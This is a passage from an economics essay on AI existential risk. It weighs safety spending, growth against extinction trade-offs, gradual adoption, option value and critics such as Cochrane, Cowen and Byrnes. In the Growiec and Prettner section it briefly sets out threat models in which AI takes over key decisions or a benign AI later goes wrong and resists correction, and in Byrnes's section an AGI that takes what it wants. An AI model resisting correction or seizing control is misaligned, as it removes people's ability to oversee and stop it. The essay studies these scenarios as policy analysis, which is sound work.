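Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after the correction if the risk is higher than 1% or if spending reduces it more than he assumes. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.915%. That is about two and a half times the reduction the same money achieves in his main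 case, but the first measures funded in a field that has had so little money may well be unusually effective.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones cites the pandemic as a precedent for spending on this scale. Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19 by cutting back economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

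Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid-19 was clearly killing people and economists could work out what the precautions cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what a government should invest in.

People's incentives also differ between the pandemic and AI. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 reduced their own risk of catching the virus, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny share of the benefit. So although the pandemic is decent evidence of how much people value their own survival, it is poor evidence that they would agree to pay for protection that everybody shares.

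Climate change may be a closer parallel, since it is also a slow, shared danger. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it, even though its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes easier to picture than AI's. Spending 5% of GDP on AI safety would be at least four times as much.

### Where the risk figure comes from

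The calculated value of removing the risk is proportional to the probability of extinction, which comes from expert opinion. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates ranging from less than 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). At 0.01%, removing the risk entirely is worth $1,000 a person. At 0.38%, the figure they report for superforecasters, it is worth $38,000, or about 2% of GDP a year for two decades. Financial markets can't resolve this disagreement, because a risk of 1% spread over a decade or two would barely move interest rates.

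Surveys may also exaggerate small risks. Lashkari lists several known biases, including tendencies to pull very low probabilities towards the middle of the scale and to overrate dangers that are easy to imagine. If a respondent writes 1% when 0.1% would better match the evidence, the spending that appears justified is ten times too large. Lashkari also quotes two critics of the survey by Grace and colleagues. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of its questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction, and the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called such work a well-funded panic campaign. A survey's funding doesn't show that its answers are wrong, but the wording of its questions can strongly affect the answers when people have no experience to draw on.

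Uncertainty about the probability doesn't have to reduce spending. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and some people feel it so strongly that they plan for the worst plausible case. If the plausible range were 0.1% to 10%, they would spend as if the risk were 10%. Even someone who averaged the two ends would get about 5%, because the high estimate accounts for nearly all of the average.

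### What the money would buy

The objection that nobody knows what several per cent of GDP would buy is harder to answer. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and a few thousand researchers could not usefully spend it. Jones's parameter for effectiveness is a guess, so he tries almost every value from zero to 99%.

Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development. Most of the proposals he looked at would affect how quickly companies build AI. If the choice is to slow down, the cost includes lost growth as well as the salaries of safety researchers. He estimates that total AI investment was about 1% of American GDP when he was writing, so a safety budget of 5% of GDP would have been five times as large.

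Jones's reason for governments to be involved is that an AI company that risks everyone's lives bears only a small part of the possible loss, so it will take too many risks. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax might do some good even if the research failed, because it would discourage the riskiest activity.

### Trading growth against extinction

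If making AI safer mostly means having less of it, society needs to know how much growth is worth giving up. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

The answer depends on γ, which also appears in the interest-rate formula and measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility (the well-being that people get from consumption) is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, however rich people already are. When γ is higher, utility is more curved, and each doubling adds less than the one before. When γ is 2, for example, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, so well-being approaches an upper limit.

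If an AI offers 10% growth for a 1% risk of catastrophe, society should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's average consumption. That multiple is now about six. It rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The rise is slow with logarithmic utility and fast with more curved utility.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
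|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. This result also depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI brings only five times as much growth as risk. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on under any of the three curvatures.

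In a second version of the model, society either adopts AI permanently and faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it and grows at 2% a year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting in order to adopt AI.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
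| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies so little risk because well-being has a ceiling. On the model's scale, life today scores 6, death scores 0 and life with unlimited consumption scores 7. Risking a certain 6 for a possible 7 makes sense only if the chance of death is below one in seven. People would also get richer without AI, which halves the limit to about 7%.

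In the first version of the model, Jones assumed that growth stops once the AI is turned off. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the same ordinary growth to that version. In the case most affected, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Economists disagree about the curvature. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates from people's behaviour are above 1. But Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which suggest a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8. In those studies, a 10% higher income goes with a 5% to 10% higher value of life. With a curvature of 2, the same difference in income would go with a value of life more than 20% higher. This evidence bears directly on how people trade money against survival, so it seriously challenges the more cautious results.

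It does not weaken the case for safety spending nearly as much. A patient may accept a 5% risk of dying in an operation because the benefits are large, and still pay for a better surgeon.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The last column of the table shows the main exception to Jones's cautious results. If AI also cured diseases and cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable, but extra years replace what extinction takes away, so the limit on the value of consumption doesn't apply to them.

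Caring more about the future can weaken the case against risking extinction here, though it usually strengthens it. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born every year and future lives count as much as present ones. Doubling everyone's lifespan would double the total amount of life, so someone who wants to maximise that total would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for that.

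The argument relies heavily on AI doubling lifespans, which Jones assumes for illustration. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risk. Finally, the argument assumes that society must either take the risk now or give up the benefits for ever. If waiting ten years made AI much safer, people would lose ten years of better medicine but still have it for the centuries that followed.

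### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner break the probability of extinction, which AI researchers informally call p(doom), into four steps. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The four probabilities are that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that a well-intentioned AI later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). If each is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. The formula is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who both put p(doom) at 20% may want different policies if one thinks AI will probably stay under human control and the other expects a takeover by an AI that is probably benign.

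In this framework, people are safe from AI as long as they make the important decisions, but they are too slow for growth to explode. Growiec and Prettner therefore compare growth of 1.75% a year under human control with growth of around 30% a year after an AI takeover. In their preferred case, where utility has a curvature of 1.5, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45%.

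The 0.28% is much lower than any of Jones's limits because it rests on an odd assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and their results imply that average consumption is about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive. That figure would be right if a person could survive on a dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, people would then already have more than 99% of the well-being that unlimited consumption could give them, so a boom would add almost nothing. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, as Jones assumes, the same growth rates and curvature give a limit of about 16%.

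Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so people left with an eighth of it would be only about seven years behind. The 87.5% is also the value of removing the risk completely, and they don't estimate how much research that would take. Their conclusion that the world underinvests in safety is well supported, but more by the small size of current budgets than by the 87.5% figure.

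### Why gradual adoption can be best

Society can also adopt AI slowly and watch for trouble. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

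Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has about a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and to speed up adoption as confidence in its safety grows.

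The prospect of faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. More capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. This argument holds only if a disaster would do a lot of damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the dangers at the same pace whether or not they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, delay is much less attractive.

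Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media firm, for example, may profit from disinformation that weakens democracy. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each industry, based on the harm the technology could cause there. Where that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning the technology from the most dangerous uses. Their argument supports caution without requiring research spending of several per cent of GDP. It also applies to labour-market harm, since they include mass unemployment among the possible disasters.

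### Comparing extinction with lost jobs

The same arithmetic can compare lost jobs with a risk of extinction. Suppose AI puts 10 million Americans out of work for 20 years and each loses $60,000 a year. Ten million is roughly the number of lost jobs that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, a scenario they gave a 14% chance. The lost pay comes to $600 billion a year, or about 2% of GDP, and $12 trillion over the 20 years. The table divides the losses among all Americans.

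| Danger | Expected loss per American |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of extinction | $100,000 |
| A 0.1% risk of extinction | $10,000 |
| A 0.01% risk of extinction | $1,000 |
| 10 million jobs lost for 20 years, for certain | $35,000 |
| The same job losses, with a 14% chance | $5,000 |

A 1% risk of extinction is nearly three times as bad as the certain loss of 10 million jobs, and about 20 times as bad as a 14% chance of losing them. The extinction risk would have to be 0.35% to equal the job losses in the first comparison, and 0.05% in the second. Someone who shares LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% should therefore worry more about jobs, while someone who accepts the median answer of AI researchers should worry far more about extinction. On these figures, the disagreement over priorities is largely about the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure.

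The table values only Americans alive today. Including the rest of the world and all future generations would make the loss from extinction much larger. The table also counts all the pay lost by workers as a loss to society, although much of it may go to the owners of the machines that replace them, so the labour total is too high as a measure of lost output.

But an average per person also doesn't show who bears the loss, and a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost half their income. If a displaced worker's consumption falls by half, the harm is about 1.4 times the dollar loss with logarithmic utility, and twice the dollar loss with a curvature of 2. This adjustment could raise the figure for the certain loss of 10 million jobs to $70,000 per American, which is still below the figure for a 1% risk of extinction.

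Counting only lost pay also leaves out the political harm that Acemoglu fears and the loss of purpose that may come with losing work. Lashkari suggests that mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power could count as existential catastrophes even if nobody died. If mass unemployment brought even a small chance of permanently ending democracy, part of the labour-market risk would count as catastrophic risk.

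How to divide a budget depends on how much harm each extra dollar prevents, which even a perfect measure of the two losses wouldn't show. Spending $10 billion on wage insurance moves nearly that amount to people who have lost pay, and auditors can check that it arrived. Spending the same amount on safety research is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 340,000. That threshold is low, but nobody could observe whether a research programme had met it.

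## The case against acting in advance

If a government can't tell which tools will help workers, or whether its safety research is lowering the chance of extinction, it might do better to leave AI alone until it knows more. Cochrane argues this about almost any attempt to steer the technology. Cowen argues more narrowly that nobody can foresee an AI catastrophe well enough to justify slowing AI down. Both arguments rely on the value of waiting for information. Economists can calculate that value, and the result sometimes favours acting early.

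### Why Cochrane would wait

Cochrane set out his position in an essay for a collection by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Stanford HAI, *The Digitalist Papers*, 2024). The same lab later published the July 2026 statement that he ridiculed. In the essay's conclusion (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *AI, Society, and Democracy*), he answers Acemoglu, who had written that disrupting complex social and economic relations has unforeseen consequences, so society should not leave its institutions in the care of technology entrepreneurs. Cochrane agrees that the consequences can't be foreseen, but argues that regulators can't foresee them either, so competition, the courts, the press and universities should deal with problems as they occur.

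He was no more willing to regulate in July 2026. On a Cato Institute podcast, he said that economists normally expect anyone who proposes a rule to identify a market failure, where private decisions leave society worse off, show how the rule would correct it, and consider how the regulator might fail too. He complained that the statement's signatories had skipped all three steps.

On jobs, he thinks early action could cause the unemployment it is meant to prevent. Firms hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss, and he puts the cost of firing someone in Europe at $100,000. If AI displaces many workers, they will need other employers to risk hiring them, and laws that protect existing jobs make that less likely.

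On safety, he objects to making companies satisfy a regulator before they release a model, as drug makers must before they sell a drug. At least two of the signatories favour such a rule. Chatbots are a means of communication, so he expects officials to start by checking what a model says about the 2020 election or Tiananmen Square. He also suspects the companies' motives, because a firm that has spent $100 billion on a model that will be out of date within about six months has good reason to want rules that keep competitors out.

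The risk of censorship is real, but it depends on what the regulator may test. A law that confined the tests to hacking and biological weapons would give officials less excuse to ask about elections, though later governments could widen the law. As for the AI companies' motives, Martin Wolf concedes in *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) that they may want a cosy cartel, but points out that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power.

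### What past technologies show

Cochrane's evidence comes mostly from history. Governments did not steer the development of the steam engine or the Wright brothers' airplane. They did steer nuclear power, and he says it was shut down for a generation because of vague fears, leaving the world with a climate problem and expensive electricity. Europe likewise went without genetically modified foods. He found it hard to think of a case where steering had helped innovation. When his host suggested the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines, he agreed that they were a great example, and he also credited public funding of basic research.

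Nuclear power is his best example. An accident does visible damage, while the harm from not building a power station is spread thinly among people who breathe coal smoke or pay higher bills, so politicians tend to be too cautious. But governments also created the industry, since the first power reactors grew out of military programmes. The history shows that restrictions can be harmful and hard to undo, but not that government steering never works.

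The history of aviation supports reacting to problems as they appear, but only when people survive the first failures and can learn from them. Flying became safe partly because investigators learned from each crash, and a crash kills a few hundred people at most. Governments can likewise observe the first job losses and respond before most of the others happen. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, although smaller accidents might come first.

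Early restraint seems to have worked at least once. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of new DNA techniques, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits them with keeping research from getting ahead of safety. But they were scientists with much less money at stake than AI companies. The same article contrasts them with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

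That contrast helps answer Cochrane's question about the market failure. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company which holds back a model for safety loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Every company might prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Jones also points out that a company bears only a small part of the loss from a disaster. Together, these two problems are a textbook market failure. Cochrane's other two demands are harder to meet, because nobody has shown that a regulator would fix the market failure without making other problems worse.

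### Cowen's agnosticism about extinction

Cowen (2023) compares AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that printing would help bring about both the scientific revolution and the religious wars of the seventeenth century. He thinks AI's distant effects are just as unpredictable, and recommends "radical agnosticism", meaning that we should treat every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He adds that it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a society would adapt to change, so people who argue about the distant future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

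This bias is plausible and may well inflate survey estimates, but agnosticism doesn't justify a probability close to zero. Many unlikely scenarios could add up to a substantial chance of disaster, just as a lottery often has a winner even though each ticket is unlikely to win. Removing even a 0.01% risk of extinction would be worth about $340 billion, if one values American lives in the usual way. Someone who had no idea what AI would do could hardly be sure that the risk was lower than that.

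Cowen's case against delay doesn't depend only on the probability. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a pause would not preserve it. He thinks a pause would give China time to catch up, leaving the world with what he calls a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of an international agreement, and he expects AI to help with other existential risks. He doesn't oppose safety research and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

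Cowen wants stronger evidence before governments go further. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) says that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too ready to give the state more power. He also found that they lacked a formal model that others could examine. Economists have since produced several, including those of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, but these models take the probability of extinction as given, so they only partly meet his demand.

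### Would a real pessimist bet against the market?

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen also suggests that people worried about AI show their sincerity by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. The science writer Tom Chivers had objected that he expected AI to make the economy boom, with a small chance that it would kill everyone, so betting against shares would be either a mistake or pointless. Cowen replied that worriers can keep their shares and buy puts as well, and that most disasters would go through a frightening stage in which the puts paid off before anybody died. Since few worriers buy puts, he suspects that they don't really expect things to go so badly.

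Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that people worried about safety expect AI to become extremely powerful first, so most of their investment advice has been optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. This explains why they own shares, which Cowen had already allowed for, but not why they have no insurance.

The cost of insurance may explain why some people who worry about AI don't buy put options. Suppose a put costs $5,000 a year and pays $250,000 in a crash. That is a fair price if the chance of a crash is 2% a year. Someone who thinks AI raises the chance to 3% would expect to get back $7,500 for every $5,000 spent. But sellers usually charge more than the fair price for protection against a crash, which could easily wipe out the expected gain. The payout might also arrive only shortly before money stopped being useful. A worrier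 who buys no puts may be inconsistent, but the market test is weak evidence about whether the danger exists.

### Cowen's signature

Cowen's decision to sign the July 2026 statement surprised his allies. The economist David Henderson thought the word "steer" sounded like government control, and was disappointed in both Cowen and his colleague Alex Tabarrok. Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, guessed that Cowen was "just expressing mood affiliation", meaning that he signed because he liked the statement's general attitude.

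The statement doesn't mention extinction, so Cowen's signature did not mark a change of mind about it. Two months earlier, in Lichtenberg (2026), *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, he stressed the problem of adjusting to a new reality rather than mass unemployment, and a call to prepare for an economic upheaval fits that view. In August he renewed his challenge to buy puts. Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c’è la sfida* reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Cowen described it as a brief, apparent pause before a further acceleration, and that Cowen sits on Anthropic's council of economic advisers. He has moved closer to the organisers on the economy, or at least on the need to prepare, but is as sceptical as before about extinction.

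### What waiting is worth

A simple example shows when waiting is better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI is harmful. A government can restrict it now or wait five years, by which time everyone will know whether it is harmful. The example covers two five-year periods. In each period, a restriction would cost $30 billion in lost benefits, and a harmful AI left unrestricted would do $100 billion of damage.

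If the government acts now, it pays $30 billion in the first period. In the second, it keeps the restriction only if the AI has turned out to be harmful, which adds an expected $6 billion (20% of $30 billion) and brings the expected total to $36 billion. If the government waits, its expected loss in the first period is $20 billion (20% of $100 billion). Adding the same $6 billion for the second period gives an expected total of $26 billion, which is $10 billion less than acting now.

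A government that had to decide once and for all would do best never to restrict the AI, at an expected cost of $40 billion. Being able to decide later is therefore worth $14 billion, an amount economists call option value. This value exists only because the government expects to learn something and can still act on it. The next table shows what happens when a mistake on one side or the other can't be undone.

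| Policy | Expected cost if the government can repeal the restriction | Expected cost if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $36 billion | $60 billion |
| Wait, when later action stops the harm | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| Wait, when the harm is permanent | $40 billion | $40 billion |

Cochrane's reading of nuclear power belongs in the right-hand column, where restrictions outlast the reasons for them. Acting early then costs $60 billion, and waiting is better in both rows. In the left-hand column, acting early is better if the harm is permanent, because a government that waits can no longer prevent the second period's damage. Acting early would also be better in the right-hand column if the damage were permanent and ten times as large, because waiting would cost $400 billion, while a restriction that nobody could ever repeal would still cost $60 billion.

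The same reasoning that favours patience about jobs favours early action against catastrophe, because extinction is the extreme case of permanent harm. However, the example assumes that the restriction works. If China built the same system anyway, the government would bear the burden of the restriction and still suffer the damage, so Cowen's point about rivals is a stronger objection than his agnosticism. The example also assumes, like Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that the government learns the truth whether or not anyone uses the AI.

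Commentators disagree about how long a halt to AI would last. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, since people would hardly forget about something so useful. She regards the harm from too much regulation as tiny compared with the harm from too little. Cochrane's examples suggest that a halt could last a generation. If AI would otherwise add half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen guesses, losing all of that for 30 years would leave the economy about 14% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a large loss, but far less serious than extinction. A halt would sacrifice much more if AI were going to produce explosive growth, so a forecast of modest growth weakens the economic case against a pause. A pause limited to stronger models would sacrifice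 less growth still because, as Rodriguez notes, people could keep using today's models and get better at using them.

### Whether governments can respond in time

The option to wait is worthless if the government can't respond quickly enough later. If officials in the example began work only once the harm was obvious, and then needed the whole second period to pass a law and hire staff, waiting would cost $40 billion, the same as never acting.

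Amodei thinks this is close to the real situation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Governments can move quickly in an emergency, as they did during the pandemic, but mainly with tools they already have. Raising an existing benefit is much easier than setting up an agency that understands frontier AI.

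Cochrane's argument from ignorance can also support acting early. Korinek, who helped organise the July statement, said "We are driving in the fog", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported. A driver in fog slows down because of what may be ahead, even without knowing what it is. Wolf argues for slowing AI on the same grounds, calling its risks unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. But slowing AI would require a way to restrain its development and some assurance that competitors would not race ahead, and governments have yet to arrange either.

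The American tax code already favours spending on software over spending on staff, so a government that does nothing still encourages companies to automate. Cochrane's defence of competition gives no obvious reason to keep that bias.

### Preparing without steering

Much of the dispute over the July statement came from combining two kinds of action, preparing for AI and steering it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab called for urgent preparation when it announced the statement, but the statement ended with a call to steer AI. Steering changes which systems companies build or how people may use them, while preparing leaves those choices alone and makes it easier to respond later. In the example, preparation that let the government act on time would be worth up to $14 billion, so people who want to wait have the most reason to pay for it.

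Better data is the cheapest form of preparation. Governments could ask employers more often which tasks they have handed to AI, and track graduates who never find a first job. They could also pass a law that extends unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 whenever unemployment passes 7%, and ends the extension when it falls back. If AI never raised unemployment that far, it would add almost nothing to the law's cost, and the law would still help people in an ordinary recession. Because the law needs no forecast, it should appeal to a sceptic like Berger, who expects painful disruption without lasting mass unemployment and warns readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own.

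Sceptics differ in how much preparation they accept. Cowen signed the call to prepare and pays for alignment research. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* suggests that existing institutions may be enough, and cites the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as a warning that interventions can be bad ideas. Cochrane accepts public money for basic research but sees no need to subsidise more studies of AI's economic effects, because economists already produce so many. That objection is weaker against collecting data, which individual researchers can't easily do themselves, and his own policy of reacting to problems in real time depends on noticing them.

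Cochrane's worry that preparation will turn into steering is more serious. He points to an order in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asks officials to look for early warnings of disruption in the labour market but also to consider worker-owned companies and subsidised employment. Cochrane calls these ideas old answers in search of a new question. Legislators could reduce the danger by fixing in advance what triggers each measure and when it expires.

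The line between preparing to intervene and intervening is hardest to draw for catastrophic risk. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. A government could build that ability without using it, but to be able to halt a dangerous training run, it would need to know where the large computing centres were and have legal power over their owners. Cochrane would probably regard that power as steering already, even if no official ever used it.

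## How economists come to their views

Cochrane based his case against steering AI on the history of steam engines, aeroplanes and nuclear power. Most economists who forecast AI's effects also start from what earlier technologies did to output and work. This approach has kept many of them from repeating mistakes like Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Critics reply that it works only as long as AI resembles those earlier technologies.

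### Starting from the past

Karger and colleagues asked survey participants to explain their forecasts in writing. They used a language model to sort the explanations by theme and checked the results by hand. When economists explained why powerful AI would add so little to growth, they most often pointed to slow and uneven diffusion, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned limits on energy, chips and data centres. One wrote that power plants and robots "need to be built first".

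Economists also drew on past growth rates, which forecasters call base rates, though less than their critics tend to assume. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, relied on base rates most and were the only group to give historical growth as their main reason. Starting from base rates is therefore hardly peculiar to economists.

The growth record is good evidence, but the conclusion depends on how far back one looks. American incomes kept growing at their usual pace while electricity, cars and computers spread, and anyone who had predicted that one of them would permanently raise the growth rate would have been wrong. But for most of history, output grew by a small fraction of a per cent a year, and someone in 1750 who extrapolated from the previous three centuries would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

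The economists in the survey in effect treated AI as a technology comparable to computers. Their forecasts imply that by 2030 AI will speed up total factor productivity growth about half as much as information technology did in the late 1990s, and by 2050 about as much.

Their predictions for particular jobs also resemble past trends. Karger and colleagues showed each participant ten of 43 groups of occupations and asked which would grow by 2030. Economists expected more work in health, personal care and the armed forces, and less for clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Their answers were unrelated to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models can do. Machine operators and assemblers lost work in earlier waves of automation, but a chatbot can do little of their work. Still, only about 16 economists judged each group, and they may also have been thinking about trade or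 an ageing population.

### The lump of labour and the bank teller

Economists are quick to accuse people who predict mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the false belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. When machines make goods cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, which people or machines then have to produce.

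The lump-of-labour fallacy concerns only the amount of work. If machines can also do the new tasks, the amount of work can keep growing while wages fall, as happens in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

Economists in the survey applied the rule with qualifications. Many participants expected AI to replace workers at first and new occupations to make up for the lost jobs later, but mainly if progress was slow or moderate. Economists also wrote more than other groups about people who would stop looking for work because their skills had become obsolete.

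Bank tellers are the favourite example of why automation need not destroy jobs. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s, yet banks kept employing tellers. The economist James Bessen explains that branches needed fewer tellers, which made them cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The total number of urban tellers therefore fell by only about 7%, and they spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services.

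The story is true, but people often draw too much from it. Cash machines weren't the only reason for the expansion, because new laws in the 1990s also let banks open branches across state lines. The story also stops too early. Teller jobs survived a machine that took over one of their tasks, but the number of American tellers has fallen by more than a third since 2010, as banking by phone has left customers with less need for branches.

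### Waiting for data

Economists trust a model more when somebody has measured its inputs. Acemoglu took the figures for his forecast from published studies, so Aghion and Bunel could dispute them one at a time and show how much each mattered, which they could not have done if he had relied on a hunch.

Researchers can measure only AI that already exists. This disadvantage would be minor in a study of tractors, but it is serious for a technology that improves as quickly as AI did in 2026.

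Slow publication makes this worse, though less than it used to. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017 and published the volume in 2019. Economists now release working papers long before journals accept them. Karger and colleagues closed their survey in February 2026 and published it in March. The longer delay comes before the writing, while firms adopt a tool and statisticians collect the records.

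Early productivity figures can also understate the gains from AI. A firm that adopts AI spends money on retraining and new ways of working, which national accounts don't count as investment. Its costs rise before its output does, so its productivity looks poor until the changes pay off. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, and several participants used it to explain why they expected larger gains by 2050 than by 2030. If they are right, weak productivity figures today are little reassurance that AI's effects will stay small.

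### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) that economics courses teach ideas that work for most things but mislead people about AGI. By AGI he means chips, software and robots that can do on their own what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new trade. He accepts that no such technology existed when he wrote.

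Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. An AGI is not a person, so they tend to class it as capital, along with equipment such as injection-moulding machines. Byrnes thinks it would behave much more like a worker because, unlike such equipment, it could look for a better job or set up a rival firm.

He claims that the market for AGI would never settle at a stable price. He bases this on two principles that economists already accept. The first is that adding workers doesn't permanently make work less valuable, because there is always something else worth doing. The second is that products usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. Both would apply to AGI, so making more copies would lower their cost without exhausting the demand for what they do, and making still more would be profitable.

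Humanity has grown in a similar way, from a few thousand people to 8 billion, but people take decades to raise and train. Byrnes's other example is a cyanobacterium, in effect a factory that can copy itself in a day using sunlight and common materials.

Byrnes also objects to using GDP to measure how much the world has changed, because a cheap invention can transform life while barely affecting GDP. His most serious objection is about trade. Economics students learn that trade leaves both sides better off than isolation, but a strong enough side may do even better by taking what it wants. People who know the history of colonialism ask what a more powerful species would want and who would have the weapons. Byrnes thinks economists stop asking these questions once they have classed AI as a machine.

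Some economists agreed with Byrnes in the comments. A professor who called himself a "doomer" wrote that his colleagues tacitly assume that AI will always be a tool. He would rather divide inputs into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do them. Another commenter objected that a market can balance at any moment while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists have long studied growing economies. The objection is correct, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's main point that growth could be extremely fast.

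The criticism fails as a charge against economic theory. Korinek's equation adds machines to human workers as equals, and Growiec and Prettner model an AI that takes over and kills everyone. Even Cowen, one of Byrnes's targets, had described AI as partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher productivity. The criticism is more convincing about what economists assume when nobody asks them to think about AGI. Byrnes retreated to a similar position. He regretted some of the "sass", said computer scientists make mistakes too, and admitted he might be wrong about what economists are thinking.

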